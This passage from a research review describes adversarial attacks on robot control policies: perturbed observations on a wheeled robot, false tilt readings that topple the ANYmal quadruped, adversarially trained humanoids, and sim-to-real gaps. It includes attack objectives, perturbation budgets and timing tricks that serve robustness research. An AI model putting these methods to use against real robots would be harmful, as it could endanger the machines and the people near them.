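The attack changed each of these numbers by up to 0.1, as an intruder in the robot's perception software might. The group didn't attack the camera itself, and the altered numbers may not match any image the camera could produce. If the policy receives speed in metres per second without rescaling, a change of 0.1 is also large, because 0.1 m/s is more than a quarter of the speed limit.

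The robot drove segments of up to 300 steps from a fixed start. A step was unsafe if the robot exceeded 0.36 m/s or turned faster than 0.85 radians per second. An operator marked each exit from the track, which ended the segment. The last column of the table also counts the steps never driven after an exit.

| Disturbance (ε = 0.1) | Access to the victim's network | Segments that left the track | Average share of steps counted as unsafe |
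|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform random | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Action difference, two versions | None | 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 | 34.7% and 30.8% |
| Demonstration-based attack | None | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Maximum cost, adapted version | Critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Action difference | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Demonstration-based attack | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

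The median segment under the demonstration-based attack lasted 93 steps, so most of the attack's 65% comes from steps that were never driven. The number of exits is easier to interpret. With five random segments, the 95% upper bound on the exit rate under random noise is about 45%. But if random noise were as harmful as the attack, there would be only about a 1 in 2000 chance that all 17 exits would fall among the attacked segments. At ε = 0.2, the attack with access to gradients caused exits in 9 of 9 segments, compared with 0 of 9 for random noise.

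The results come from four sessions over two days, and the group didn't interleave runs from different conditions, so a draining battery or a change in the light could have affected one condition more than another. Every session ended with undisturbed driving, and the robot stayed on the track, so gradual deterioration is an unlikely explanation, but a temporary change in the middle of a session remains possible.

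When the attacker had access to gradients, the action-difference attack did as much damage as the safety-directed attack, although it had done almost none to the speeding cars in Bullet. A large steering error in either direction probably takes the robot off a narrow track.

The trial shows that an attack on observations can make a physical robot unsafe. It doesn't test whether failures found in simulation also occur on physical robots, because the policy was trained on the robot itself. Results from this kind of wheeled robot also provide no evidence about balance.

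### False tilt readings on a quadruped

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly compared simulation and hardware using a four-legged robot called ANYmal. They mainly attacked a walking controller from the winning entry in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They based the limits of the attack on experience with robots in the field.

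| What the adversary could change | Range | Used on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning | Yes |
| Error in the estimated orientation | ±3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Yes |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | No |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The group did not perturb the joint readings because modern joint encoders are almost exact.

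They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\mathbf{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \|\theta_i\|_\infty .$$

The adversary's reward falls by 1 for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. The auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}_t$ rewards it for tilting the torso, shaking it and pushing the motors past their torque limits, so it can learn before it causes its first fall. The last term, a product of the norms of the adversary's weight matrices $\theta_i$, penalises abrupt changes in its output. Without that penalty, the output jumped between extreme values, which the errors of a real state estimator don't do.

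When Shi and colleagues replaced this objective with the negative of the controller's own reward, the adversary made the robot follow commands badly and strain its motors, but never learned to make it fall. This is direct evidence that an attack on reward can miss a fall that another attack with the same limits would find.

On the real robot, the group attacked only the commands and the estimated orientation, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3° and stayed upright with errors of up to 2°. Both results matched the simulation, which is stronger evidence that the simulation predicts the real robot's behavior than a shared failure alone would be. However, the group stopped the robot before it hit the floor. They also don't report how many trials they ran, so the result shows that this failure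 can happen on the real robot but not how often.

They also compared the robot's estimated orientation with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor. The estimator's own error peaked at almost 3°, and they conclude from this that the risk of such failures in normal operation is "non-negligible". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the attack shaped the error over time while also steering the robot with hostile commands. In simulation, within the same limits, orientation errors, commands or forces alone never made the robot fall with this controller, but any two of them together did. To cause a fall, an ordinary estimation error would therefore have to coincide with the wrong command or a badly timed push, and nobody measured how often that happens.

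Ordinary testing could easily miss such a combination. In simulation, the group tried four standard push tests on a simpler controller that walks without terrain data. None made it fall in 1000 trials, while a trained adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. The group also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, taking 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary restricted to similar information and to five changes per second took 1.38 seconds.

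The group then retrained the competition controller in simulation, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the random disturbances. New adversaries using orientation errors of up to 5° failed to topple the robot under the retrained controller, both in simulation and on hardware, even when an operator added further disturbances. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. Retraining changed the average error in following commands by no more than 0.008 m/s, so the controller did not lose speed as the hardened Bullet cars did.

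Retraining can still leave a controller vulnerable. In a simpler simulated example, the group retrained a controller against pushes from one side, but a new adversary toppled it by pushing from the other.

### Humanoids trained against attacks

Two hardware studies from 2025 trained policies against adversaries, then tested them on physical robots without one. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in the Isaac Gym simulator. Their adversary can alter observations, actions and motor settings. It is rewarded for causing falls and instability but penalized for each time step in which it attacks, so it learns to attack at vulnerable moments, such as when the robot approaches a staircase.

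The attack-trained policy was compared with one trained by domain randomisation, a standard method that varies the simulator's physics and noise at random. In simulation, the randomised policy succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances. Under the adversary, it succeeded in none, while the attack-trained policy succeeded in 95.7%. The table shows how often each policy crossed real terrain, with 20 attempts per cell.

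| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all terrains, failures dropped from 36 to 10 in 100 attempts. The randomised policy often tripped over thin ridges between terrains that barely showed up on the robot's elevation map. Nobody attacked the robot in these trials, so they show that training against an adversary can help with ordinary hazards, but they don't show that the robot would withstand a deliberate attack.

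The other study, *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), tested a two-legged robot on an indoor course of about 100 metres. Adversarial training cut its time from about 6 minutes to 3.1 minutes. The robot completed the course both with and without adversarial training, so the comparison gives little information about falls.

### Where the simulator and the machine differ

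Simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), real motors change the timing and size of contact forces, which is a primary reason that policies stable in simulation often fail on hardware. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that, with a controller that plans using an explicit physics model, the robot's foot also touched the ground later than in simulation, and the controller reduced the leg's torque until contact. An attack timed to a simulated footstep could miss the real one, but a late footstep also makes the robot less tolerant of other errors.

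**State estimation.** Gymnasium's walker receives its torso height and speed exactly. A real robot has to infer such quantities from noisy sensors, and its designers may leave them out of the policy's inputs, which also gives an attacker fewer inputs to perturb. The humanoid policy trained by Zhang and colleagues has no direct reading of forward speed. *BeyondMimic* (2025) sometimes omits inputs that depend on state estimation for G1 movements such as getting up from the ground.

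**Delay.** The one-number body used throughout shows how much this can matter. With an immediate reading, no false reading below about 0.156 can push its lean past 0.2. If the reading arrives one step late, the lean follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 0.9\,(x_{t-1} + \delta_t).$$

Without an attack, the body still settles, but it wobbles first. An attacker who times the errors to that wobble needs errors of only about 0.014, less than a tenth as large. A controller designed for the delay would do better. Real delays also vary. In *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC*, computation averaged 12.5 milliseconds in simulation and occasionally reached 20 on the robot. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes a case in which missed computing deadlines alone made a small humanoid fall.

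A fall in Gymnasium ends the episode, however gently the body lands. On a real humanoid, *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict when a fall is unavoidable and another to take over and limit the damage. Cutting the motors is a poor alternative. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 humanoid that went limp underwent higher accelerations and joint forces than one that moved to protect itself. In *Not an Accident* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues made a real G1 collide with an obstacle by inserting an ordinary-looking task. They warn that an emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall. Protective software reduces the damage from a fall but does not necessarily make one less likely, and false readings might delay its response.

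A perturbation budget of 0.05 on an unscaled angle in radians allows an error of 2.9°, close to the estimation error measured on ANYmal. The same budget on a joint angle is far larger than a good encoder's error. Forces are easier to compare between simulation and hardware. *ADAPT* (2026) applied a downward force of 10 to 40 newtons to a simulated humanoid's hand, then hung weights of 1 to 4 kg from the real one. The weights exert almost the same force, though they also add inertia.

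Engineers can narrow some of these differences. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fitted friction, damping and delay using about 20 seconds of joint movement recorded with the robot's legs in the air. The fit was good enough for policies to transfer without randomised dynamics, but the recordings contain no direct information about contact because the legs touched nothing.

### Do benchmark attacks exaggerate the danger?

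There are good reasons to think that simulated attacks overstate the danger to physical robots. Many benchmark attackers can alter every reading independently at every step, including joint angles that a real robot measures almost exactly. ANYmal withstood every single type of attack once Shi and colleagues set realistic limits on the size and speed of changes. Benchmark agents can also be unusually fragile. The ordinary MuJoCo humanoid in the 2020 fall test fell almost every time even when undisturbed, whereas in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a real G1 kept or recovered its balance when researchers pushed and dragged it. But that test was informal, and the researchers did not search for the most harmful push.

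Other evidence suggests that benchmarks miss real dangers. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a policy trained with standard randomisation failed every real trial with a 15 kg payload and every trial on oiled ground, even though nobody was attacking it. After researchers adapted it using about 30 minutes of real data per task, it succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. A benchmark that disturbs only a robot's sensor readings on a dry, flat floor would reveal neither weakness. An attacker also may not need access to the robot's software. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), researchers used simulation to design patterned objects that misled a real robot's vision-based policy almost as well as they had in simulation.

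Benchmark attacks probably exaggerate the danger from accidental sensor errors, because real errors rarely follow the most harmful sequence. An intruder who controls the perception software can choose that sequence and need not stay within the sensor's normal error. A reward-based benchmark may understate the danger from such an intruder, because in simulation a search aimed at causing falls toppled ANYmal, while the same search aimed at lowering reward did not.
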